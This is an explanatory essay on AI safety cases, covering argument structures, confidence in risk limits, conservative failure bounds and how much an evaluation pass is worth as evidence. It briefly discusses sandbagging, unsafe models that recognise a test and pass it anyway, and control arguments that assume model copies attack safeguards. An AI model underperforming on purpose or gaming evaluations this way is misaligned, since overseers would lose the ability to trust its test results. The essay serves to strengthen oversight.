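# How safety cases for AI systems should state confidence and treat evaluations passed by luck

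## What a safety case is and what counts as a pass

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer or operator writes it, a reviewer examines it, and a regulator or company board relies on it when deciding whether the system may run. British law and defence procurement have required safety cases for decades, most famously for nuclear plants. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

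### Where safety cases come from

Safety cases grew out of accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews six British industries and traces the first legal requirement to the 1957 fire at the Windscale nuclear site. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, introduced licensing and the duty to produce a safety case. Offshore oil took on the same duty after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. On the railways, the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988 changed how operators assessed risk, and safety case regulations came in 1994, when privatisation was splitting the network among many firms. In British aviation, military aircraft need a safety case and air traffic services use them. Civil airliners do not need one for certification, and they have an extremely low accident rate.

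In these industries, safety cases shifted the reasoning from the regulator to the operator. Under the older rules, the regulator prescribed design features and the operator showed that the plant had them. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to explain why this particular plant meets it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that, as a consequence, reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, and that a list of the good practices the developer followed, however long, is not enough to do so.

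Safety cases are widely used, but how well they work is less clear. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence, beyond case studies and anecdote, that regulation through safety cases prevents more accidents than regulation without them. Industries adopted the method because it seemed obviously better to spell out the reasoning than to leave it implicit. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is a well-known failure that missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had reviewed the loss of one of these aircraft, told a nuclear industry audience that the safety case had generated a great deal of paper calling the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". He called the underlying habit "paper safety".

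### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases for AI use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is a record that establishes facts bearing on a claim, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that links evidence to a claim, or several smaller claims to a larger one.

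The template that Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out for cyber misuse shows how the parts fit. Stripped down to a single branch, the claims run from general to specific:

1. Deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Even without safeguards, the model would not make attackers noticeably better at familiar kinds of cyberattack.
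3. The model cannot bring a technical non-expert up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
4. On a set of test tasks in finding such weaknesses, the model scored no higher than an apprentice would.

The first statement in such a list is the top-level claim, which the whole argument is meant to establish. Nobody can check this claim directly, but an evaluator can check the statement about test scores, and the safety case has to show how that statement supports the top-level claim.

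The developer argues mainly in two steps. The first is to divide a broad claim into parts. Cyber risk, for example, is divided into familiar and novel attacks, and familiar attacks are divided into scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. Testing every scenario is impractical, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The second step is to replace a claim about the world with a claim about something testable. To judge whether a model could help criminals attack a power station, evaluators give it "capture the flag" exercises, in which it must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. These exercises are proxy tasks, which means that success at them is supposed to go along with success at the real task.

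The substitution is sound only if the exercises resemble real attacks, the score threshold matches what real apprentices can do, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. The notation records conditions like these as side-claims, which tend to be the weakest part of the structure. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists, developed a strict method for safety cases called Assurance 2.0. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires that the subclaims and the side-claim together entail the parent claim. If they only "strongly suggest" it, either the step is fallacious or a subclaim is missing. The cyber template does not meet that standard, and Goemans and colleagues do not claim that it does. They leave several side-claims about completeness as bare assumptions and accept that some of the claims could turn out false.

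The branch on novel attacks, which the list above leaves out, is weaker still. Nobody can write test tasks for an attack nobody has thought of, so the template supports the claim "no risk of novel cyberattacks" with evidence that the developer will monitor for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. Their objection is about notation, but the gap is real, because monitoring gives reason to think only that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond to it, which is a much weaker claim than that there is no risk of one.

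A safety case also has a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, users reach the model only through the developer's servers, an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff, and the argument allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software. If actual progress exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

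### Types of argument for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four types, and most later work uses this classification.

In an inability argument, such as the cyber template, developers claim that the system is not capable of causing the harm in any realistic setting, even with every safeguard removed. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system or find ways to misuse it) lists the strategies that could lead to disaster and designs proxy tasks that any such strategy would require. Developers then train the model specifically on those tasks, and the argument succeeds if the model still cannot do them. Clymer and colleagues think the hardest part to defend is the assumption that the red team is about as inventive as the people who will later try to misuse the system, since no red team will find every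 strategy.

A control argument is based on safeguards, such as monitoring or restricted internet access, that prevent harm even though the system has the capability to cause it. The worst-case assumption is that some users and some copies of the model will pursue the best attack open to them, and the argument is meant to show that these attacks fail. A trustworthiness argument also applies to a system that has the capability, but its claim is that the system will not use it harmfully because it behaves as intended across a wide range of circumstances. However, deployment may differ from testing, and a rare input may trigger behaviour that no test sampled. In a deference argument, the fourth type, humans rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have themselves earned trust.

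Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these types in roughly that order as systems grew more powerful. In 2024 the first type was still the main one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities behind certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough for those risks. It expected that much more capable models might need other arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then included safety cases, or something close to them, in their plans for such models.

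AI safety cases rely heavily on testing the finished model, more than older safety cases rely on testing the finished machine. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification and can argue from the design, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it, and a later update may change the answer. Feakins and colleagues accept that the technology is new but not that this excuses the approach. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that its not having crashed during testing is a small part of the argument. They want evidence from the whole life of an AI system, including choices about training data and methods. Habli, Hawkins and Paterson (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, also argue for a whole-system approach. The criticism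 is fair, and it makes reliable evaluations more important, because a misleading test result can invalidate the entire case when a developer has little other evidence.

### What counts as a pass

In an AI evaluation, evaluators give a model fixed tasks under fixed conditions and score what it does. Some evaluations run automatically. Others measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help than without it.

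Evaluators use "pass" in opposite senses, to mean either that a result supports the safety claim or that the model showed a dangerous skill. On a test of dangerous capability, a low score supports the safety claim, so Goemans and colleagues describe a model that "fails" a set of vulnerability tasks as helping the developer's argument. When they write of what it takes "to pass the selected CTF challenges" (CTF is capture the flag), passing means showing the dangerous skill. A reader told only that a model passed a cyber evaluation can't tell whether the result supports the safety claim.

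In a safety case, a pass is an evaluation result that the developer counts in favour of the safety claim, so what qualifies depends on the argument. In an inability argument, a pass is a low score. In a control argument, it is the red team's failure to get past the safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, it is usually a long run of sessions in which the model did nothing forbidden.

In each of these, the developer treats an absence as evidence, but an absence can have several causes. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the evaluators wrote poor prompts or withheld useful tools, or that the model deliberately underperformed. Goemans and colleagues call the second cause "prosaic underelicitation". Researchers call the third sandbagging, and Goemans and colleagues still treated it as hypothetical in 2024. AISI made a similar point about red teams, whose failure to break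 a safeguard is evidence only if there is positive reason to believe that they were skilled and had strong incentives to succeed. High scores on a dangerous task are much easier to interpret, because they show that the model can do it.

### An example, and the doubts it invites

Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software for a user with little supervision. This example and its figures are invented. The company's top-level claim is that the agent takes an unauthorised action on an outside system in at most 1 in 10,000 sessions. A session is one piece of work, from the user's first instruction to the agent's last step. An outside system is any computer or account that the user hasn't given the agent access to. The company's evidence is 3,000 test sessions in which the agent took no such action.

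Those 3,000 clean sessions are the pass. The risk limit is 1 in 10,000, the highest rate of harm that the claim allows. This is separate from how confident anyone should be that the true rate is below that limit. The argument rests mainly on trustworthiness, because an agent that can do this job can presumably reach other people's systems too. If the company ran the tests with network restrictions switched on, the argument also rests partly on control, and the result does not carry over to a customer who switches those restrictions off.

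A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it held, would break a step of the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases (2024)* distinguishes three kinds by what they attack, and the coding agent can suffer from all of them:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim itself is false. Customers might report unauthorised actions in several of the first few thousand live sessions.
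- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The logging software might have missed some network connections, in which case the company knows only that it recorded no unauthorised action.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence standing and attacks the inference. Perhaps the test tasks never gave the agent any reason to touch an outside system, so that a reckless agent would have come through them just as cleanly.

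The reckless agent's clean record would be a lucky pass, meaning a pass that depends so little on the property claimed that an unsafe system could easily have produced it too. A lucky pass can also happen by chance, if the sessions that would have gone wrong didn't come up.

Developers have an incentive to overlook such doubts about their own product. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, recommend recording and arguing each doubt in the safety case, to guard against confirmation bias and leave a record for later reviewers. Sometimes the developer can show that a doubt is unfounded, or remove it by changing the system or rerunning the test. A residual doubt is a defeater that the developer has examined, has not removed, and knowingly accepts. For example, the coding company might admit that its tests contained few sessions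 lasting longer than a day, judge that hardly any customers will run one, and release the agent anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, allow this only where the developer has shown that the doubt poses negligible risk, so the company would need to give its reviewers some support for its judgment about customers.

Residual risk is the probability and size of the harm that remain after all safeguards are in place. Unlike residual doubt, it is a property of the deployed system rather than of the argument. Better evidence can reduce the doubt about very long sessions without making the agent any safer. Even if the company's claim were certain, some residual risk could remain, because the claim allows an unauthorised action in 1 of every 10,000 sessions and a popular coding agent runs a great many sessions.

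## How to state a risk limit and the confidence in it

A reviewer needs to know both the coding agent's risk limit, 1 in 10,000 sessions, and the confidence that the true rate is within that limit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, say that a safety case should include both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. Engineers work out the first with reliability analysis. Experts judge the second, and those who are 95% confident expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

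The risk limit and the confidence in it measure different kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knew the agent's failure rate exactly still couldn't say which session would go wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, call this aleatory uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what happens in the world. In practice nobody knows the rate exactly, and they call that uncertainty epistemic because it lies in the assessment. More evidence can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but lowering the failure rate itself requires a better agent.

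The same evidence gives less confidence in a stricter risk limit. Bishop and colleagues consider a safety system that has handled 4,602 demands without failure, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. If the tests resemble real use and the testers notice every failure, this record gives 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, but only about 37% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. A developer can therefore raise its confidence just by loosening the limit, so a confidence figure is almost meaningless without its limit.

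### Where the probability stands

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three places where a probability can appear: inside the claim, outside it, or in a standard from which the developer takes it.

The coding company's claim includes a probability, "at most 1 in 10,000", so the evidence and reasoning have to support that figure along with the rest of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the best approach whenever somebody needs an explicit number.

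A probability stated outside the claim is a judgment about how reliable the argument is. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and past records show that such forecasts are wrong 1 time in 20, he can add that he is 95% confident. The 95% describes the reliability of his forecasting rather than the weather. Forecasters can check thousands of old forecasts, but nobody has a comparable record of AI safety cases that turned out right or wrong, so for now an outside probability is mostly expert opinion.

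A developer can support a claimed probability of harm by showing that it followed a standard that links a given amount of safety work to a given level of risk. Makers of aircraft software use DO-178C this way, and carmakers use ISO 26262. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself how much work is enough.

Even an established standard leaves some doubt about what a failure rate borrowed from it means. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at Level A, the most critical level, and fewer for the levels below. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers whether the extra work justifies a lower failure rate or greater confidence in the same rate. It argues that the link to failure rates is indirect, because safety work gives engineers confidence that faults are rare, and they infer from this that failures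 will be rare too. If that's right, a borrowed failure rate still depends on somebody's judgment of the work behind it.

### What doubt does to the limit

Suppose the coding company says it is 95% confident in its limit. A regulator then has to decide what to do about the 5% chance that the risk is above the limit.

British nuclear regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B reactor. According to Bishop and colleagues, the original requirement was that the software-based protection system fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in that figure. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the looser figure, and testing after licensing supported it. At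 one stage the reasoning seems to have been that because the experts were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, everyone could treat 1 in 1,000 as true.

Bishop and colleagues worked out when that reasoning is legitimate, using a bound that Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, had derived earlier. The derivation needs only one statement from an expert: "I have confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y." The chance of failure on the next use is the average of all the possible failure rates, each weighted by how strongly the expert believes in it. The expert hasn't said how that belief is spread out, so the derivation takes the worst spread that fits the statement:

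- All the belief in rates up to y, which amounts to 1 − x, sits exactly at y.
- All the belief in rates above y, which amounts to x, sits at 1, meaning failure on every use.

The average is then

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

and no other spread that fits the statement gives a higher figure. For the coding agent, x is 0.05 and y is 0.0001, so the bound is 0.050095, or about 5%. The doubt has swamped the limit. If the company tightened its limit to one in a million and kept the same confidence, the bound would still be about 5%.

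The Sizewell reasoning therefore works only at very high confidence. An expert who wants to treat a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 as true because they believe in a limit of 1 in 10,000 must hold that belief with 99.91% confidence. Bishop and colleagues accept that a bound this strict is of little practical use when the expert has only prior belief.

The 5% is an upper bound on the chance of an unauthorised action in a single session, not a prediction that one session in twenty will go wrong. The worst case behind it combines a 95% chance that the agent misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions with a 5% chance that it misbehaves in every session. Over 1,000 sessions, that gives about a 14% chance of at least one unauthorised action, whereas a steady rate of 5% would make one almost certain. Bishop and colleagues warn that a bound for a single use can't simply be multiplied out over a system's lifetime.

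### A second limit

An obvious objection to the bound is that it assumes certain failure whenever the claim is false. No one expects a coding agent that exceeds its risk limit to attack an outside system in every session, and the company has already recorded 3,000 sessions without an attack.

One reply is to use the test results to lower the bound on the chance of failure per demand. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert begins with 99% confidence that a system fails on at most 1 in 2,000 demands, or 0.05%. The bound is 1.05% before any testing, 0.057% after 50 demands without failure, and 0.0504% after 1,000. It falls partly because a single success rules out certain failure. However, the calculation assumes that the tests represent real use, that the testers catch every failure, and that the expert reached the 99% without relying on the same tests, which would count the evidence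 twice. The company would have to defend all three assumptions before using its 3,000 sessions this way.

The other reply is to say how bad things could be if the claim is false. The company adds a second, looser limit z and argues that the rate can't be higher than that. The doubtful part of the belief then sits at z instead of 1, and the bound becomes

(1 − x)y + xz

If z is 1 in 1,000, this is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000145, or roughly 1 in 6,900. That is about 345 times lower than before.

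The improvement depends entirely on z. Bloomfield and colleagues considered an expert who is sure of being wrong by no more than a factor of 100, and thought this position possible but "harder to defend". The formula treats z as certain, which it rarely is. If the company is only 99.9% confident in z and assumes certain failure for the remaining 0.1%, the bound becomes nearly eight times higher, at 0.00114, and most of that figure comes from the 0.1% of doubt.

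The company could add a third limit, and then a fourth. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a method like this, the "chain of confidence", in which assessors estimate how wrong they might be, then do the same for that estimate, and so on. The chain ought to end in something firmer than another estimate. Their example of a firm argument is that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core contains too little fissile material. They consider this much stronger than an estimate that such an explosion is unlikely. The equivalent for the coding agent would be to run it on a machine with no outside connection, which few customers would want.

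Doubt can raise the average failure rate even without a worst-case assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues also modelled an expert's belief about the failure rate as a log-normal curve, which has a long tail towards high rates. They fixed the most likely rate at 0.003. As confidence that the rate was below 0.01 fell to about 67%, the average rate rose to 0.01, more than three times the most likely value.

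Twelve safety experts also judged a protective function from a nuclear research project. Three doubted it and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that the rate was below 0.01, yet the average rate implied by their beliefs was 0.01. So under ordinary assumptions, doubt raises the expected failure rate by a factor of a few rather than several hundred. The size of the increase depends on the tail of the distribution, which experts know least about.

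### How the requirement rises with severity

Bloomfield and Rushby call the choice of a risk limit a social and political question, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. A developer cannot answer it by testing. People seem to accept deaths from cars more readily than deaths from trains or aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby cite one judgment that the tolerable risk of being killed by a self-driving vehicle is 100 times lower than that of being killed in an accident caused by a human driver.

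Civil aviation bases its limit on the lifetime of a fleet. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must be so unlikely that nobody expects one "during the entire operational life of all airplanes of one type". Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that this allows at most about one failure per billion flight hours, because all the aircraft of one modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each.

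The coding company could do the same calculation. If it expects its agent to run a billion sessions, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows 100,000 unauthorised actions. This may be tolerable if the typical action is a stray request to a public website, but not if it is deleting a hospital's records. A single limit for "unauthorised actions" covers both, so the company would do better to set a separate, stricter limit for severe cases.

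IEC 61508, a general standard for computer-based safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that has to act only occasionally, each level is a range of failure probabilities per demand, and each level is ten times stricter than the one before. The last column of the table below uses the x + y − xy bound to give the confidence an expert would need in the stricter end of a level's range in order to treat the looser end as true.

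| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand | Confidence needed in the stricter end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99.1% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.91% |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.991% |

Each level adds another nine to the required confidence. By the same reasoning, a chance of one in a billion would require 99.99999991% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a real expert would ever claim as much as 99.999%, and think nobody would believe one who did. Aviation instead reaches its figures through disciplined development, backed by flight experience as it accumulates.

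The standard contains little about confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues found that the 1998 edition's software part does not mention it, while the hardware part calls for better than 70% confidence in failure data. In their log-normal example, confidence that low would nearly put the average failure rate in the next level down. Higher levels require more evidence, but the standard gives no guidance on how much confidence a given amount of evidence provides.

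After Sizewell, an official British study group discussed a remedy. British safety law already expects operators to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, and under the proposal they should also be as confident as reasonably practicable that they had done so. According to Bishop and colleagues, nobody had adopted the proposal by 2011.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to setting their own criteria for deciding whether a severe risk is acceptable, and to applying those criteria with a safety margin.

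OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is partly a public summary of how the company meets the Code, is an example of this. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if, for example, a single incident kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars of damage. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do, such as whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company says it considers the probability of harm as well as the scale, but its rules for accepting a risk set no maximum probability. OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and documents why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification.

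A capability tier describes what a model can do. It doesn't state a risk limit or a level of confidence, and somebody still has to show how often harm would follow from the capability. The safety margin comes closer to stating confidence. OpenAI gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule it out, even without direct evidence that it has. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. However, "rule out" could mean 90% confidence or 99.9%, and by the reasoning above those can lead to very different amounts of risk.

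### Numbers, sound arguments and words

People who work on safety cases disagree about how much of this to state in numbers. Bishop and colleagues want numbers for both the risk limit and the confidence in it. They write that at Sizewell nobody could say clearly how confident the assessors were in the figure they accepted, or how confident the regulator needed to be. They argue that a risk assessment can include the experts' doubt only if somebody states it as a probability.

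Bloomfield and Rushby attach a probability only to an argument that already meets their strict logical standard, because a gap in the reasoning may hide a safety flaw and probabilistic methods are bad at finding gaps. They use the resulting figures to compare arguments, and write that the absolute values "carry little significance". In 2025 they stopped recommending the general use of their earlier methods for adding up doubts across an argument.

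Robin Bloomfield is an author on both sides, and the positions are easier to combine than they first appear. Stating 95% confidence doesn't fix an argument with a missing step. But a reviewer who knows only that an argument is sound doesn't know whether the remaining doubt is 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000, and that difference determines the result of the conservative bound. A developer justifying a severe risk therefore needs both a sound argument and a number for the remaining doubt. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in part of a cyber misuse case and found it difficult to do credibly, but they thought that the attempt improves the safety case.

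Others prefer words, such as the "very low" risk found in some AI developers' reports. British defence guidance from 2007 describes confidence only as high, medium or low. Words have an advantage, since few experts can tell a 99.9% belief from a 99.99% one and a string of nines suggests false precision. But people attach different numbers to the same word. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale for questioning experts in which "confident" means 90% and "very confident" means 99%, while an example in IEC 61508 labels 95% confidence "low" effectiveness and 99.9% "high". "Very low risk" is worse, because a reader can't tell whether it refers to the failure rate, the doubt about that rate, or a mixture of the two.

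Aviation's rule is also written in words, but it works because anyone can convert it to a rate by counting flights. Verbal bands are useful if readers can convert them to numbers too, which requires the developer to publish the range each word stands for and use separate words for risk and confidence. In numbers, the coding company could say it is 95% confident of at most 1 unauthorised action in 10,000 sessions, and 99.9% confident of at most 1 in 1,000. It should add which kinds of session this covers and where each confidence figure comes from.

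### Telling the people who decide

The executives who decide whether to release a system may have little technical training. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them confidence visually rather than in text where possible. But a green dial pointing to 95% would reassure an executive who should be asking about the other 5%, so the display also needs to show the limit and the size of the possible error. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" for those who will run the system, explaining why it is safe, why anyone should believe this, and in what setting the claim holds.

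The executive's understanding is a separate matter. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that decisions are speeding up and that AI tools can now produce a coherent safety case that no human fully understands. They propose a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top-level claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make this decision. The evidence comes from testing whether that person can explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise the safety argument. The same tests cover the system in its setting, the decision and its framing. The decision-maker also records what they do not understand and whether it matters.

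Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for its robots. They devised tests for each ability but had not yet tried them on anyone, so there is no evidence that executives who pass would make better decisions. Such questions would at least be easy to write for the coding company. For example, an examiner could ask an executive how the worst-case chance of an unauthorised action in the next session would change if the argument for the second limit failed. The answer is that it rises from about 1 in 6,900 to about 1 in 20.

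## What a passed evaluation is worth as evidence

A pass supports a safety claim only to the extent that an unsafe system would have been likely to fail the same test. Before crediting the coding company's 3,000 clean sessions, a reviewer has to ask how likely that record would have been if the agent exceeded its risk limit. If such an agent would almost certainly have produced the same record, the record is almost no evidence of safety.

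Quite different schools of statistics arrive at this question. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who judges tests by their error rates, requires them to be severe. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) reports her definition that a hypothesis passes severely only if it would very probably not have passed had it been false. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the idea to predictive software, with a test designed so that flawed models will probably fail it. Bayesian statisticians, who express beliefs as probabilities, turn the question into a ratio that a reviewer can use to calculate how much a pass should change their confidence.

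### The likelihood ratio

The calculation is simplest in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 75% confidence is odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

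Suppose safe systems pass each of two tests 90% of the time. Unsafe systems pass the strict test 10% of the time and the lax test 80% of the time. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 on the strict test and 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 on the lax test. The table shows how each pass changes a reviewer's confidence that the system is safe.

| Confidence before the test | After passing the strict test | After passing the lax test |
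|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 90% | 52.9% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 91.0% |

A developer who reports only that safe systems nearly always pass has left out how often unsafe systems pass, which is the difference between the two tests. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) calls the missing step "measure the denominator". Its example is the claim that a language model can reason. Correct answers support this claim only weakly if a model that had memorised the answers, or found a shortcut to them, would have given the same ones.

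Failing the lax test is more informative than passing it. A safe system fails 10% of the time and an unsafe one 20%, so a failure halves the odds that the system is safe and lowers a reviewer's confidence from 50% to 33%. A developer that publishes its passes but dismisses its failures as early problems is therefore discarding its more informative results.

The denominator is hard to measure, partly because "unsafe" covers so many systems. An agent that takes an unauthorised action in 1 session in 9,000 breaks the company's limit, and so does one that takes such an action in 1 session in 10, but the first would pass far more often. The company has to say which unsafe agents it means and find some way of estimating how often they would pass, such as training a few copies of the agent to misbehave and putting them through the same sessions.

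A developer can at least say in advance which results would count as bad. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state which results would have significantly changed their conclusion. If no result would have changed it, a reader learns nothing from the conclusion, because the developer would have reached the same one about an unsafe system.

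### Passes that count against the claim

It is tempting to assume that a pass can at worst be worthless. The statistician I. J. Good constructed an example in which an observation that agrees with a claim is strong evidence against it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, retell it as a warning to people who write safety cases. The claim is that all ravens are black, and there are two possible worlds:

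- In the first world there are 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds.
- In the second there are 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds.

Somebody picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This outcome is about ten times more likely in the second world, where the claim is false.

Something similar could happen with an AI model. Suppose that safe models pass a test 90% of the time, because they sometimes blunder, while the unsafe models that worry the reviewer recognise the test and always pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.9, so a pass should make the reviewer slightly less confident that the model is safe. Whether real models behave like this is an empirical question, but a reviewer who never estimates how often unsafe models pass would not notice if they did.

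### Weight and confidence

The likelihood ratio measures how much a test contributed, which a statement of confidence does not reveal. Suppose the coding company was already 94.4% confident in its agent, and passing the lax test raised that to 95%. The company can truthfully tell the regulator that it is 95% confident and that the agent passed its evaluation, even though it had nearly all of that confidence before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to judge how much the evidence adds before asking how confident they are in the claim.

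Confirmation measures put a number on this contribution. Good's own measure, which came out of wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Using base-10 logarithms, a pass on the strict test scores 0.95 and a pass on the lax test 0.05. A measure that Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed in 1952 uses the same two probabilities:

(probability of a pass if safe − probability of a pass if unsafe) / (probability of a pass if safe + probability of a pass if unsafe)

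The measure is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8 for the strict test and (0.9 − 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.06, for the lax test. It runs from −1 to 1. Evidence that is equally likely whether a system is safe or unsafe scores zero, and evidence against the claim scores below zero.

Under Good's measure, the scores of independent results add up, so 19 independent passes on lax tests would outweigh one pass on the strict test. But a developer can seldom get 19 independent passes, because whatever let an unsafe agent through the first time will probably let it through again. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unexpected given only the first, but expected if the claim is also true. After one set of successful tests, more successes of the same kind are expected anyway, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a different kind of evidence, such as an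 analysis of the software itself.

All of these measures still require an estimate of how likely the system was to be safe before the evaluation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the standard example of a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having it. People asked to estimate that chance put it at 85% on average. The positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the strict test, yet the person probably doesn't have the disease. Similarly, a system that passes an evaluation with a good likelihood ratio can still be more likely unsafe than safe if there was strong reason to worry beforehand.

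Bloomfield and Rushby advise against making a numerical score a rigid criterion. They suggest trying out different numbers to train one's judgment, then judging the evidence in words. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which weighed Google DeepMind's evaluations in this way, also reports verbal grades, because the outside reviewers found the probabilities too subjective. Verbal grades seem right for most AI evaluations, where nobody has measured how often unsafe systems pass. But even a rough estimate is enough to tell a ratio of 9 from a ratio of 1.1, which is usually the distinction that matters.

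### Which claim the result supports

The same result can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. The data came only from planes that had returned, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. These figures were good evidence that a plane could survive heavy damage to the fuselage, but weak evidence that the fuselage most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the engines.

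Bloomfield and Rushby use the story to separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and they recommend judging evidence by how strongly it supports the useful claim. The coding company's logs are excellent evidence that its monitoring software recorded no unauthorised action in 3,000 test sessions, but the useful claim is about what the agent will do for customers. An agent that would misbehave for customers might well leave the same logs, so the likelihood ratio for the useful claim is lower, perhaps much lower.

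### Right by accident

So far we have discussed unsafe systems that pass. A safe system can also pass for a reason unrelated to its safety, and philosophers have a well-known way of describing what is wrong with that.

Bertrand Russell imagined someone who looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. The conclusion is correct, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Looking at a clock is normally a good reason to believe it shows the right time, yet few people would say that this person knows the time.

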